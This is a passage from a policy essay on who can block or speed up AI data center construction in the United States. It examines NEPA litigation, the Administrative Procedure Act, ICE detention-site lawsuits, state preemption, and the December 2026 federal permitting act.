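Klein and Thompson count NEPA, the federal environmental review law, among the main obstacles. The Environmental Law Institute thinks they are wrong to blame it. The institute reports that review times are falling and the rate of lawsuits is low, and it cites a finding that only 5 percent of wind and solar projects between 2010 and 2021 needed a full impact statement. In a survey, developers blamed environmental regulation for delays in fewer than 15 percent of their projects. Agencies finished 41 percent of impact statements within two years in 2024, up from 24 percent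 five years earlier, after Congress set a two-year limit in 2023.

Critics of NEPA have their own figures on litigation. In *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson (2023) studied 355 major projects that completed a full impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over almost two-thirds of the solar projects and nearly a third of the power lines. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors faster building, studied NEPA cases that reached the appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of them, but the cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the permit was issued.

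The two sides are mostly counting different things. If 5 percent of wind and solar projects need a full statement and opponents sue over 1.5 percent of all projects, then as many as 30 percent of those with full statements could end up in court, which is much closer to Bennon and Wilson's figures. Most projects have little trouble with NEPA, but the largest ones often face a lawsuit, and a developer choosing between a large project and a small one will take that into account. Neither set of figures measures how much of the delay was worthwhile because the study improved the project.

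Data centers on private land seldom need a full federal review, so the institute's other arguments matter more here. It argues that the main obstacles to clean energy are local opposition and the wait for a grid connection, now around five years at the median. It cites a study that found bans on wind or solar power in 15 percent of US counties. In a 2023 survey of developers, 30 percent named local rules and community opposition as key reasons for canceling a project. These numbers may show that NEPA is not to blame, but they support Klein and Thompson's general case, because a county can usually block a solar farm through the same zoning boards and votes that are the main means of refusing a data center.

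### Which vetoes the charge defeats

The evidence about who attends meetings is an argument against hearings where speakers can sway a board by filling the room. It is a much weaker argument against a referendum, where every vote counts equally, and no argument against a landowner's veto, because a landowner doesn't claim to represent anyone. It also doesn't show that towns should stop consulting people. Fukuyama complains that consultation has become a routine confrontation between organized groups, but he also observes that people's views on emotional subjects can change after half an hour of civil discussion with those who disagree. A county could invite randomly selected residents to such a discussion before its board votes on a data center.

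Referendums have a different weakness because a company with something to gain can pay for the campaign. Disclosure and larger fines would help against secret funding, but they would have done little about the $20 million that NextEra spent openly, since Maine's voters could find out where it came from and most opposed the line anyway. Lawsuits are somewhat better protected, because federal courts generally turn away NEPA plaintiffs whose only injury is commercial. But a competitor can get around this by paying the legal bills of a neighbor with a genuine complaint about noise.

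None of these reforms would solve the scarcity problem. If every county banned data centers after a fair and well-informed vote, existing ones would become just as valuable as if rival companies had arranged the bans. Size caps would reduce the effect by letting smaller companies build, but they wouldn't affect a hyperscaler's finished campuses. To reduce the power of companies that already own most of the compute, a government with more authority than a town would also have to act on that compute, for example by taxing it or requiring the companies to rent some of it to competitors on fair terms.

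Calling everyone with a veto an incumbent is also misleading. A homeowner in a Boston suburb owns housing that a new apartment block would compete with, so she gains financially if nobody builds the block. A family living near xAI's gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, owns nothing that competes with xAI. If the family blocks a turbine, it gets cleaner air, and perhaps a house that holds its value, but no share of any rise in the price of computing.

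A hyperscaler that loses a zoning vote can still lobby the governor, fund candidates, hire the best lawyers in the state or buy land elsewhere. The family in Southaven may have almost no influence beyond a public hearing and a lawsuit. Fukuyama dislikes government by lawsuit, but he acknowledges that wider rights to sue gave power to groups that American politics had excluded, beginning with African Americans. Abolishing those rights would hurt such people far more than it would hurt a technology company.

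Vetoes don't reliably go to the people who most need them, however. The tenants of the Kentucky trailer park had no land to withhold, and a county with retired lawyers among its residents will usually fight a project more effectively than one without. Even when powerless people win, incumbents can benefit. Residents of a poor neighborhood who stop a data center because its generators would have worsened their children's asthma aren't incumbents in any useful sense, but their victory may still let Digital Realty charge a little more for a building 50 miles away.

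## Whether the same procedures restrain an overreaching government

Governments, like companies, can hold concentrated AI power. A president might want data centers for mass surveillance, or use federal permits to choose which companies get to build. Requirements to consult the public and study a project's effects can slow a federal agency's project as well as a company's, and some people defend these requirements mainly because they can slow the government.

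### The law of 1946 and the duties added later

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the basic rules for US federal agencies. An agency that wants to issue a rule must publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to the significant ones, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains. People harmed by an agency's final decision can usually challenge it in court. A judge can strike it down if it breaks the law or is "arbitrary or capricious," which roughly means the agency ignored something important or had no reasonable explanation.

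Since the 1960s, Congress has given agencies many other duties. NEPA requires environmental studies, and other laws require agencies to consult about historic places or analyze the effects on small businesses. Alexander Mechanick, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, calls this the "hostile turn" in *The false choice between creating abundance and constraining autocracy* (2026). He argues that the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act provides most of the restraint on presidents, while the later duties impose heavy burdens and add very little restraint.

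Most of Mechanick's evidence comes from the second Trump administration. When the administration tried to stop an offshore wind farm that was 80 percent complete, a judge blocked the attempt a month later, calling it "the height of arbitrary and capricious action." The administration then tried to halt five more offshore wind projects and lost all five cases within six weeks. Courts also stopped it from ending New York City's congestion pricing and from capping the overhead costs that research grants cover. By contrast, Mechanick knew of only one case in which any of the later laws had checked an alleged abuse of power by that administration. That case blocked the conversion of a warehouse into an immigrant detention center.

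The later duties can also block rules that protect the public. The Federal Trade Commission spent more than five years on a rule to make subscriptions easier to cancel, and a court threw it out because the commission had skipped an early analysis. Mechanick also notes that the cost of new highway lanes, which trigger these reviews, has risen much faster than the cost of materials and labor, while the cost of repaving has not. The reviews may explain the difference, but so may the land that only new lanes need. He doesn't object to laws such as the Clean Air Act, which limit pollution itself.

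The two sets of laws are harder to separate than his count of court cases implies. NEPA contains no right to sue, so plaintiffs use the older APA to sue an agency for breaching a duty that NEPA imposes. The count also misses anything an agency never attempted because it expected a long review.

### Detention centers since May

The case Mechanick counted was probably Maryland's. The Department of Homeland Security bought an empty warehouse there in January 2026, initially to hold 540 immigrants, and claimed three exemptions from a fuller NEPA study. A federal judge halted the conversion in April, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Maryland v. Mullin* (2026). *Seven County* required judges to defer to agencies' environmental studies, but they have little to defer to when an agency has done no study.

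Other cases followed. In September, a judge paused construction of a detention center near Gilroy, California, over possible violations of immigration and environmental law (Ruskin, 2026, *Judge Grants Preliminary Injunction to Pause Building of Gilroy ICE Detention Facility*). On December 2, a judge in Denver stopped Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) from renovating or operating a 1,250-bed former prison in Hudson, Colorado, until the agency completes a NEPA review (Woodruff, 2026, *Judge Temporarily Halts Opening of ICE Detention Center in Colorado*).

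Some plans for detention sites ended without a court ruling. ICE gave up a warehouse in Romulus, Michigan, after the state and the city sued, according to ClickOnDetroit's *ICE abandons Romulus immigration detention center plan after AG Dana Nessel lawsuit* (2026). In June, the agency planned to sell that warehouse and six others or transfer them to other agencies, Reason (2026) reported. The seven had been bought for a total of more than $700 million.

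Lawsuits were only part of the reason. Pennsylvania had issued five orders that would have kept two warehouses off local water and sewer systems until the department complied with state and federal rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). WDBO reported that ICE officials told Salt Lake City's mayor they might have to move water and sewage by truck. The department had also changed secretaries. The warehouses were a key piece of former secretary Kristi Noem's $38 billion plan, as Hollingsworth, Foley and Santana (2026) noted in *Federal officials plan to offload some warehouses purchased for immigrant detention*.

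Mechanick's count of one is therefore out of date, but the new cases all concern the same kind of project. ICE was vulnerable because it needed particular buildings with working sewers. Environmental review did not limit whom the agency arrested. The environmental rulings required a study, but they did not decide whether the detention plan abused the government's power. People who voted for mass deportation could fairly call these lawsuits vetocracy.

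The victories are also insecure. The department told a court that it would sell its $129 million warehouse in Roxbury, New Jersey, then reversed that decision nine days later (Knapp, 2026, *Trump administration reverses course again on Roxbury ICE detention center*). In Surprise, Arizona, the company with a $313 million contract to convert a warehouse also managed the project's environmental review, which found no significant harm (Wriston, 2026, *ICE environmental assessment finds 1,500-bed Surprise detention center would cause ‘no significant’*). An appeals court overturned an earlier NEPA injunction, against the Florida detention camp known as "Alligator Alcatraz," less than two weeks after it was issued.

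Most of the successful plaintiffs were state attorneys general. They have staff lawyers and can claim injuries to a whole state, so their wins are stronger evidence that states can check the federal government than that ordinary residents can. In Hudson, a resident and a nonprofit had to sue their own town, claiming it was ignoring its land-use code and using federal preemption as an excuse, according to Law360's *Colo. Nonprofit Says ICE Facility Violates Town's Land Codes*.

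The detention cases are probably the closest precedent for a data center that the federal government builds for itself. Local zoning generally wouldn't bind such a project, so NEPA could matter more than it does for a private campus. But the review NEPA requires would cover water, noise and air, and a well-run surveillance center might have little effect on any of them. If the government rented computers in a building already in operation, there might be nothing new to review.

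### What the courts don't review

A president can avoid many of these procedures by acting personally or through the budget. In 1992, the Supreme Court ruled that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to the president. A year later, it ruled that courts can't review many decisions about discretionary spending, reasoning that Congress was better placed to oversee them. Mechanick thinks these exceptions leave the most dangerous gaps, because a Congress that the president's party controls has little incentive to object.

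Mechanick gives TikTok as an example. Congress required the app's owner to sell it or see it banned, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, but the Biden and Trump administrations both disregarded it. In *The Hostile Turn in Administrative Procedure, and the Ad Hoc Exceptions*, a follow-up in his newsletter, he explains that the law gives the decision to the president personally, so it isn't clear that anyone could successfully sue. He adds that President Trump exempted favored businesses from tariffs, but not their competitors, with almost no risk of a court stopping him.

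Government spending is slightly more constrained. Mechanick says the administration withdrew money from New York's Second Avenue subway and Hudson River tunnel as political retribution, adding months of delay. It has lost some funding cases, but mostly because of avoidable mistakes, such as breaking its own regulations. He expects later administrations to learn from them.

Officials can also avoid judicial review by doing less. Nicholas Bagley (2019) points out in *The Procedure Fetish* that courts rarely review a decision not to enforce a law. During the first Trump administration, judges could do nothing when the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement actions against polluters dropped sharply, or when it reassigned some of its criminal investigators to guard its administrator.

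Even where a duty to consult the public clearly applies, a president can tell agencies to ignore it. The Regulatory Review's *Repealing Without Procedure* (2025) describes two executive orders that instructed agencies to repeal rules without asking for comments. Such orders can fail in court, but only if somebody sues.

These gaps matter for AI. A president who wanted military AI systems to obey him personally, or wanted private use of the most capable models, would more likely issue an order or sign a contract, which the public might not know about, than propose a rule for public comment.

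### Fewer procedures, or a firewall

Bagley wants to loosen these procedures even though they sometimes restrain presidents he dislikes. Each procedure takes up staff time, gives opponents longer to organize and creates another way to lose in court, where about one in three challenges to agency decisions succeeds. This favors the status quo. It also favors businesses, which can afford to take part. Bagley counted 106 challenges to agency rules in Washington's federal courts in 2015 and 2016. Regulated companies or their trade associations brought 66, while public interest groups took part in 30.

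This is a problem for anyone who values procedure as a check on AI companies. An agency that tried to regulate them would have to answer thousands of pages of their comments and then defend the rule against their lawyers. Bagley says a government biased toward inaction will respond too slowly to new technologies, including AI.

Bagley anticipated the objection that procedures protect against a bad president. In 2019 he wrote that "President Trump is temporary; administrative law is not," and warned that rules built around fear of a bad president could do more harm than the president. Trump's return to office in 2025 makes the word "temporary" less reassuring, but it doesn't refute the point that administrative law lasts longer. Bagley's argument is weaker where it relies on Congress and the president to control agencies that have fewer procedures to follow, because this oversight is little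 help when the president is abusing power.

Julian Zelizer, a historian at Princeton, defends procedure on these grounds. Reviewing *Abundance* for The New Republic in March 2025, he wrote that rules can serve as "firewalls" against officials who abuse power in the name of efficiency, and that the purpose of a rigid rule often becomes clear only in a crisis. Hannah Story Brown similarly wrote in The American Prospect that month that calls for fewer checks on government sound very different amid mass firings and canceled spending. Revolving Door Project's *Notable Snippets from Critical Reviews of Abundance* excerpts her review.

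But the firings and cancellations happened while all the procedures were in force, so they are better evidence of the gaps Mechanick describes than of the existing rules' value. Zelizer's own example of a worthwhile rigid rule, a requirement for metal roofs in Los Angeles, is about fire safety rather than restraining government.

The detention cases support the firewall argument better. Nobody designed NEPA to limit immigrant detention, but it let Maryland sue when other laws might not have. If we can't predict which rule will matter in a crisis, there is some reason to keep spare ones, though they place a heavy burden on solar farms and railways every year.

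Bagley and Mechanick disagree about what should replace the present system. In his essay for the Social Science Research Council, Bagley hopes courts will supervise agencies less in all areas, not just in NEPA cases. Mechanick would repeal the added duties but keep the APA's protections and extend them to presidential action and spending. He thinks barring lawsuits would be a mistake because it would disable useful procedures along with useless ones.

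Mechanick's plan would restrain a president more than current law does if Congress adopted all of it. If Congress adopted only the repeal, the public would lose a check and gain nothing in return. Maryland could still have argued that buying the warehouse was arbitrary, but the department might have defeated that claim with a few pages of plausible reasons.

### Permits as punishments and rewards

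The wind farm cases also show a danger in requiring permits, because officials who must approve a project can use that power against people they dislike. The administration seems to have been hostile to wind power in general, but officials could use the same power against a particular company.

Wind developers won quickly partly because they had permits and, in one case, a nearly finished project. A developer still waiting for a decision is in a weaker position. Mechanick lists the administration's cancellation of Esmeralda 7, a proposed solar project that could have supplied nearly two million homes, among the acts that procedure failed to prevent. Stalling is even safer for the government, because although the APA lets a court order an agency to act after an unreasonable delay, judges tend to be patient with an agency that blames a staff shortage.

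A president's influence over permits extends to every project that needs federal permission, and it can help a project as well as hurt it. Citizens have a narrower veto, since a farmer can refuse to sell only her own land and a town's voters can reject only what is proposed there. Neither can speed up a project elsewhere, and no one person controls all their decisions.

Suppose two AI companies each need a federal permit for a one-gigawatt data center campus, and a proper study takes 12 months. The president likes the first company and dislikes the second. He has the agency exempt the first company from the study and approve its permit in one month, while the agency spends 24 months on the second company's permit.

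| What the law allows | Ally waits | Rival waits | Ally's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can challenge the agency | 1 month | 24 months | 23 months |
| Residents can enforce the study | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Residents can enforce the study, and the rival can enforce a 12-month deadline | 12 months | 12 months | None |
| No study, and the rival can enforce a one-month deadline | 1 month | 1 month | None |

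Residents who sue over the ally's missing study roughly halve the ally's advantage, even if they care only about noise. But fairness doesn't require a long study. Although the last arrangement does nothing for the residents, it is just as fair and 11 months faster, which supports Mechanick's view that the ability to challenge unequal treatment matters more than the amount of paperwork.

A year's delay would cost the rival company billions of dollars, by Carnegie's estimates. A town with that much leverage would still struggle to win terms on the company's AI models, but a president would face fewer practical limits. He could quietly offer to end the delay in return for political support or unrestricted use of the company's best models. This leverage would increase the concentration of power.

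The rival could sue, but it might not want to antagonize a government that also decides its other permits and contracts. It might also lose. Bagley describes a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington that an agency doesn't act arbitrarily when it follows an executive order, though he thinks the ruling was probably wrong. If courts applied it here, the company would have to challenge the order itself, and the APA doesn't cover the president.

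Citizens' rights wouldn't always help the weaker company either. Residents near the rival's site could sue over its permit, the president's supporters could pay their lawyers, and the government could deliberately defend the permit poorly. The president would find it harder to exploit landowners' refusals, since he would have to persuade each owner separately or find a legal basis for taking the land.

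County boards are in between. Their members have wide discretion and can favor a friend's project over a stranger's. But a board controls only its own county, its voters can remove it, and the president can't order it to approve a rezoning. A governor who can pause projects across a state has much more room to play favorites.

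## What removing the vetoes for speed does to power

When a legislature takes away a town's power to refuse a data center, the power to decide goes to someone else, such as a governor, a federal agency, an appointed board or the company itself. According to premise 5 of the case for scattered vetoes, none of these would be as independent a check as the people who lost the power. Since 2025, governments have removed or weakened vetoes in four ways, each of which gives the decision to a different party: state laws, special development authorities, the use of federal land, and a major federal permitting act that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026.

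### West Virginia's ban on local limits

A 2025 West Virginia law bars counties and municipalities from limiting certain large data centers "in any way," as quoted in The Regulatory Review. State officials decide which projects qualify. The law also lets these projects run on their own small power grids, so the local utility is less able to delay them. Under the original formula, the host county keeps 30 percent of the property tax and half goes toward cutting the state income tax.

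Landowners can still refuse to sell, and residents can comment on state air permits or vote out their legislators. But the county has lost almost all its leverage, because a developer can now build without its agreement. The state could have used that leverage itself. By Carnegie's estimates, a company planning a gigawatt campus might concede billions of dollars for a West Virginia site with power ready a year before any other. The legislature gave up much of this leverage by promising access in advance.

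It justified the ban by citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. A county's noise rules have little effect on either, though any government might reasonably worry about both. A better justification is that people all over the state pay for the grid and share the tax revenue, and they vote for the legislature but not for one county's commission.

Some other states have gone less far, making towns process applications faster or limiting the grounds for rejecting them. Residents still get a hearing, but their board may have to approve a project it dislikes. According to The Regulatory Review, 38 states offer tax incentives for data centers, so moving a decision to the state often gives it to officials who already want the project. New York is one exception, since its governor used state authority to halt large projects even in towns that might have welcomed them.

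### One vote for 40,000 acres in Utah

Utah's legislature created the Military Installation Development Authority in 2007 to develop land around military bases. The governor and legislative leaders appoint its board. Inside a project area, the authority can take over planning and zoning from the county and keep part of the growth in property tax revenue. It interprets its military purpose broadly enough to include a ski resort near Park City, where a hotel offers discounted rooms to service members.

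The authority's Stratos project in Box Elder County would cover 40,000 acres, about 15 times the area of Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. In the spring of 2026, the county's commissioners voted unanimously to advance the project despite local protests. They cited its economic and national security benefits, according to The Regulatory Review.

So the county did have a chance to refuse, but residents could lose control over what happens next. A county that approves one data center can normally turn down later ones or write stricter rules for them. If the authority makes those decisions instead, residents have to persuade a board they didn't elect, and voting out the commissioners wouldn't by itself return the zoning power to the county.

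This is a large loss because the site is so big. Nichols gives a range of 0.5 to 1.5 acres per megawatt for recent projects, so 40,000 acres could hold between 27 and 80 gigawatts. Nobody is likely to build that densely across the whole site, but even a tenth of the lower figure would be more than twice the capacity of the largest AI data center operating in November 2026.

A single authority can plan water, roads and power for the whole site, and it doesn't compete with neighboring towns that might accept worse terms, so it could bargain harder than a county. However, its purpose is development and its income grows with the tax base, so it has little reason to turn a project down.

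### The federal government as landlord

In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to make federal land available for AI data centers. The order required clean power and set some initial security rules, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors faster building. President Trump replaced it that July with an order that dropped the clean-power requirement. The Department of Energy then chose four sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina, both of which originated in the nuclear weapons program.

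Neighbors of these sites lose most of the protection of local zoning. It is less clear how much state law still applies to a private company that leases federal land. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock Co.* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a company mining in a national forest, but it assumed that federal law would override state land-use planning there. By that reasoning, a state might be able to limit a data center's pollution, but a county could not use zoning to block the data center.

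As a landowner, the federal government can also refuse to let a company build, or set terms for building. Unlike a zoning board, it could use a lease to require audits of an AI company's models. Federal land is therefore one of the few places where permission to build could come with conditions on the AI itself. But the president directs the agencies that write the leases, and could use those leases to favor an ally or punish a rival, just as he could use selective permitting.

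The administration has also pressured states. A December 2025 executive order told agencies to identify funding they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws." The order exempted state data center laws from a proposed federal law that would override state AI rules. But the threat to withhold funding has no such exemption, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank cited in The Regulatory Review. A state that pauses data center construction therefore can't be sure it will keep its federal funding.

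### The permitting act of December 2026

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) changes federal law more than any of these orders does. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19 (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). The House approved the Senate's version 249 to 176 on December 1, with 46 Democrats in favor (EconoTimes, *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote*, 2026). The president signed it two days later (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026).

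Four senators, two from each party, wrote the act mainly for energy projects. It doesn't change local zoning or landowners' right to refuse a private buyer, so a town that could reject a data center in November can still reject one now. It will affect data centers mainly through the power plants, pipelines and transmission lines that supply them, and through any campus that needs federal land or a federal permit.

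Fewer projects will need an environmental study under NEPA. The agency in charge decides whether a project is a "major federal action," and the act lists 15 kinds of action that never count, according to *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a guide by More Than Just Parks, a campaign group that opposed the bill. Some gas pipeline work is on the list. Johansson (2026), in *BAAJA and NEPA*, points out that exempting a project from a study isn't the same as approving it.

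A full study must take no more than two years and a shorter one no more than one. Congress had already set a two-year limit in 2023. Other changes narrow what a study covers. Agencies must drop any alternative that doesn't meet the goals of the project's sponsor, and they needn't consider research published after the review begins. A study of a gas plant for a data center might therefore leave out a smaller plant if the developer insists on a large one.

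Agencies also need staff to meet deadlines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must authorize and then provide enough money to restore the agencies' capacity. Without that capacity, an agency could meet its deadline by producing a worse study.

**Lawsuits.** The act makes it much harder to use a defective study to stop a project:

| | Before | Under the act |
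|---|---|---|
| Time to sue under NEPA | Usually six years | 150 days |
| Where the case starts | Usually a federal trial court | A federal appeals court |
| If the approval broke NEPA | The court could suspend or cancel it | It stays in effect while the agency corrects the problem |

The change in remedy matters most. In the earlier hypothetical NEPA lawsuit, deference to agencies cut the expected delay from 7.2 months to 1.2. If a court can't suspend the approval, the expected delay falls to zero, however likely the plaintiff is to win. Opponents can still use other laws, and a pending case may still worry lenders, but people who sue under NEPA have lost most of the power that delay gave them.

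The new act does little to shield private campuses from opponents, since those campuses seldom needed a NEPA study. It does more to weaken people trying to restrain the federal government. If Maryland's detention center case arose under the act, a judge might have to let the work continue. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, argues that NEPA will be almost impossible to enforce, especially against officials acting in bad faith. Sankar works for Earthjustice, which represents environmental groups in court.

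Mechanick recommended repealing such duties but keeping the right to sue, and Congress did almost the reverse. The act keeps the duty to do a study, which still takes agencies time and money, but removes most of the penalty for ignoring it.

The act may still strengthen the right to be heard. *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), an Institute for Progress paper that supports the act, explains that the act writes public comment into NEPA itself. Before, the duty to invite comments came largely from regulations, which the White House's environmental council withdrew in 2025. Residents near a federal project now have a firmer right to object, though it is harder for them to stop officials who ignore their objections.

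**Tribes.** The act treats consultation under the National Historic Preservation Act similarly. According to the Institute for Progress, the original bill wrote the consultation requirement into law but gave agencies more power over the final decision and limited court review. The Senate changed the bill to ease tribes' concerns, but Geman reports that several tribal groups still opposed it.

The Quechan Tribe was able to halt a solar project only because a judge enforced the government's duty to consult. A tribe that can't get such an order must rely on the agency's good faith. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) leaves tribes with rights and funding, including grants to their historic preservation officers.

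The federal government gains authority over the routes of some interstate power lines. Where it uses that authority, landowners will have to persuade a federal commission rather than their own state's regulators. EconoTimes reports that large computing customers must also pay the transmission costs that utilities incur for them. The act includes a program to assist communities with data centers and requires data to be collected on large computing loads.

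Congress has given many households a protection that towns and consumer groups had been fighting for one case at a time. A federal rule is better for households than a pledge that nobody can enforce. But the rule addresses bills rather than control over AI, and it may weaken opposition to data centers by removing one of the most common complaints.

### New rights for developers

The act also limits the government's power over companies. An agency can't revoke, reopen or materially change a permit that was in effect on or after November 6, 2026, if the project has a non-federal sponsor and holds all its federal permits. The six exceptions include fraud, a court order and a serious violation by the company. If an agency interferes in bad faith, the government must pay the company 25 to 50 percent of its development and construction costs, according to More Than Just Parks. A company that had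 spent $4 billion could receive $1 billion to $2 billion.

Making it illegal and expensive to take away a permit would have helped the wind developers that the Trump administration tried to stop, and the Institute for Progress presents it as protection against political abuse. It should also make selective permitting harder, because a president couldn't easily threaten to take a permit away.

Another section lets energy developers sue over permits that officials deny or delay in bad faith. It names 46 types of project, and a court can add similar ones. Developers who win receive 50 to 100 percent of the project's expected construction cost. To win, they must show an intentional pattern of decisions against their type of project, compared with the last ten years of decisions.

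That test works for an administration that dislikes wind power, but much less well for a president who dislikes one AI company. Suppose two companies each want a gas plant for a data center on federal land. If the president approves one quickly and stalls the other, that doesn't show a pattern against gas plants. The stalled company might do better under a separate section on unreasonable delays. A small company would also have to pay lawyers for a long fight with a government that may be its customer.

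Protecting permits from a vindictive president also protects bad permitting decisions. Vladeck (2026), a law professor, warns in *263. Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA* that later administrations will find it very hard to undo this administration's permits. He thinks the power line reforms are overdue but objects to the limits on courts. He discloses that he is a trustee of Earthjustice.

Seventeen state attorneys general raised similar concerns, objecting to the permit protections, the limits on NEPA lawsuits and the changes to Section 401 of the Clean Water Act. Section 401 gives states something close to a veto, because a federal agency can't license a project that may discharge into protected waters if the state refuses to certify it. New York used this power in 2016 to block a gas pipeline. C2ES Action (2026), the advocacy partner of a climate think tank, replied that the act would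 bring more clean energy, lower prices and lower emissions. But it granted that the attorneys general had raised "hard questions" about which reasonable states could disagree.

Attorneys general won most of the detention cases, so their objections deserve some weight. They also have an interest in keeping their own powers, as do the agencies and developers on the other side.

### Faster permits in exchange for security

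In early 2025, the Institute for Progress proposed a more deliberate exchange. The federal government would create "Special Compute Zones," where companies could quickly build AI data centers of at least 5 gigawatts, nearly five times the size of the largest one operating in November 2026. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants. In return, AI developers and computing firms would have to protect their models against theft by foreign governments.

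The institute sees this as a way to correct a market failure. A model costs an enormous amount to train but much less to run once somebody has stolen it. Good security would therefore benefit the whole country. But it is expensive and slows a company down, so one that invests in it may fall behind a rival that doesn't. If every company must improve its security to get electricity sooner, none has to choose between security and speed.

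This plan is rare in using permission to build as leverage over how a company handles its AI. Unlike a town, the federal government has intelligence agencies that could check whether the company complied. The plan therefore supports premise 4, that control over sites can serve wider purposes, and suggests that a national government could use that control better than a county board.

But the plan would move power away from local people. The institute suggests old coal sites, existing nuclear plants and federal land "where local control is limited" as possible locations. It would also use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president emergency powers over industry, to speed up construction. Executive branch officials would choose the zones and the companies.

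Few companies could afford a 5-gigawatt campus, so the zones would probably favor today's leaders. Security of this kind guards against outsiders, but the coups Forethought describes depend heavily on insiders. An executive with exclusive access to a powerful model might welcome rules that kept everyone else away from it. Tight security could also make a secret loyalty harder to discover if it kept independent researchers out.

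The government could easily improve the exchange by requiring, in addition to security, outside audits for hidden loyalties, records of who uses the most capable models, and access for smaller companies and universities to some of the computers. The developer would probably accept, because even a three-month delay to a 5-gigawatt campus would cost about $9 billion, if Carnegie's estimate for a small data center scales up. It would be harder to make the government keep to these terms when the president would rather relax them for a friend. Congress could put the terms in a statute and let competitors or state attorneys general enforce them in court.

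### Is the new decision-maker a better check?

The best support for premise 5 comes from Utah and West Virginia, where legislators moved a decision away from local government without giving anyone a clear duty to restrain the builders. A company that once had to win over many county boards can now focus on one department or authority. Officials there see the same lobbyists every year and may hope to work for them later. The county board also knew the developer, but it had to answer to 300 angry neighbors as well.

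Critics of scattered vetoes can point out that if 20 towns each had a 90 percent chance of refusing, the company would probably still find a site. A single state agency with the same chance of refusing would keep it out nine times in ten. Moving the decision to the state can therefore create a much stronger check if the agency is willing to refuse, but there may be no check at all if the agency favors the company.

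A higher level of government can also demand information that a town board would struggle to get, such as the ownership records in the Texas audit. Only a legislature can regulate AI models directly or make large companies share their compute. A legislature also represents people who have no vote in the town.

Congress didn't use these advantages very well in December. Senators put the permitting act into H.R. 2347, originally a short bill about taxes on damages for sexual abuse. Vladeck complains that the text reached the Senate floor without a hearing, a markup or a committee report. A town that rezoned a farm with so little notice might well have lost in court. An outgoing Congress passed the act weeks before Democrats took control of both houses. Treisman (2026), in *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill*, notes that the Senate debated the bill little and that tribal, public health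 and historic preservation groups asked the House to improve it or reject it.

Still, the act had support from both parties, labor unions and energy companies, and it followed several years of negotiation. Supporters also told Geman that President Trump wouldn't have signed a different version. This makes the act more representative than the procedure suggests, though its sponsors never had to show that its limits on lawsuits would survive a careful public hearing.

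Faster building might also reduce concentration by letting more companies build. A small AI company that can't wait three years for a power line gains more from cutting the wait to one year than Amazon does. But if companies keep building in the same proportions as they have recently, faster construction would leave the five largest owners' share about where it is. To change that, the government would have to reserve grid connections or land for smaller firms, which none of these measures clearly does.

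Premise 5 therefore depends on what replaces the veto. It is a weak defense of NEPA lawsuits against private data centers, because those lawsuits were seldom much of a check. It is stronger for lawsuits against the federal government, because the act removes a remedy and leaves the same president in charge of the agencies. It is fairly strong for a preempted county, unless the state uses its new power to ask for something.

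### Getting a right back

How much harm a mistake would do depends on how easily people can reverse it. Executive orders are the easiest to undo, as President Trump showed when he replaced President Biden's data center order after six months. West Virginia could repeal its ban with an ordinary vote of its legislature. Changing the permitting act would require approval from both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and a president's signature.

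In Tsebelis's model, a lost right is hard to restore because the veto players that once protected it can also block its return. The industry had to persuade enough legislators to take zoning power away from towns. After the law changes, the towns have to persuade enough legislators to reverse it, and the industry can use money it earns from the buildings to oppose them.

Public anger can overcome this, as it did when most states strengthened owners' rights after *Kelo*. That case involved homes, and most people could imagine losing theirs. A clause about whether courts may suspend an unlawful permit is harder to explain to the public, but data centers are unpopular enough that voters may punish legislators who force one on a town.

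Restoring local vetoes won't remove what companies built while the vetoes were suspended. Suppose a state suspends them for three years and its compute triples each year. For every unit of compute at the start, there will be 27 at the end, so 96 percent of the total will have been added during the suspension. The share that depended on the suspension would be lower if companies put many of the new chips in old buildings. But when compute grows quickly, even a short suspension could cover most of the computers that will ever matter to a local dispute.

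The permitting act makes this problem worse for projects with federal permits, since a later president can't reopen most of those permits merely because the public has changed its mind. This rule is reasonable because investors won't finance a ten-year project that a new president can cancel. A compromise would be to protect the building but let later governments add rules on how its owner uses AI, since a construction permit can be secure without including a permanent right to run any model for any purpose.

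### The race with authoritarian states

Vetoes that slow construction in the United States might also shift power to countries with fewer checks. Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill suggest that authoritarian states may have an advantage in rapid industrial growth. Their governments can clear people off land, ignore opponents of a power plant and direct savings into factories. These powers would matter more once AI and robots could do most of the work, because physical construction would then be one of the main limits on growth.

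The Institute for Progress notes that China built 25 gigawatts of nuclear power between 2014 and 2019, while a new transmission line in the United States takes ten years on average. The United States has recently added about 500 miles of lines a year, down from about 4,000 in 2013. The institute also argues that training models domestically makes them easier to oversee and protect from theft. If refusals in Ohio move a campus to a country where nobody can sue the ruler, they have done little for people who fear concentrated power.

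How serious the danger is depends on how much capacity the refusals remove. The United States had around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, or three times as much as everyone else together. Suppose the stock would triple each year everywhere, but opposition prevents a fixed share of the new American capacity, which nobody builds elsewhere. If *x* is that share, the American stock grows by a factor of 3 − 2*x* each year, and the time until the rest of the world catches up is

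years = ln 3 ÷ ln(3 ÷ (3 − 2*x*))

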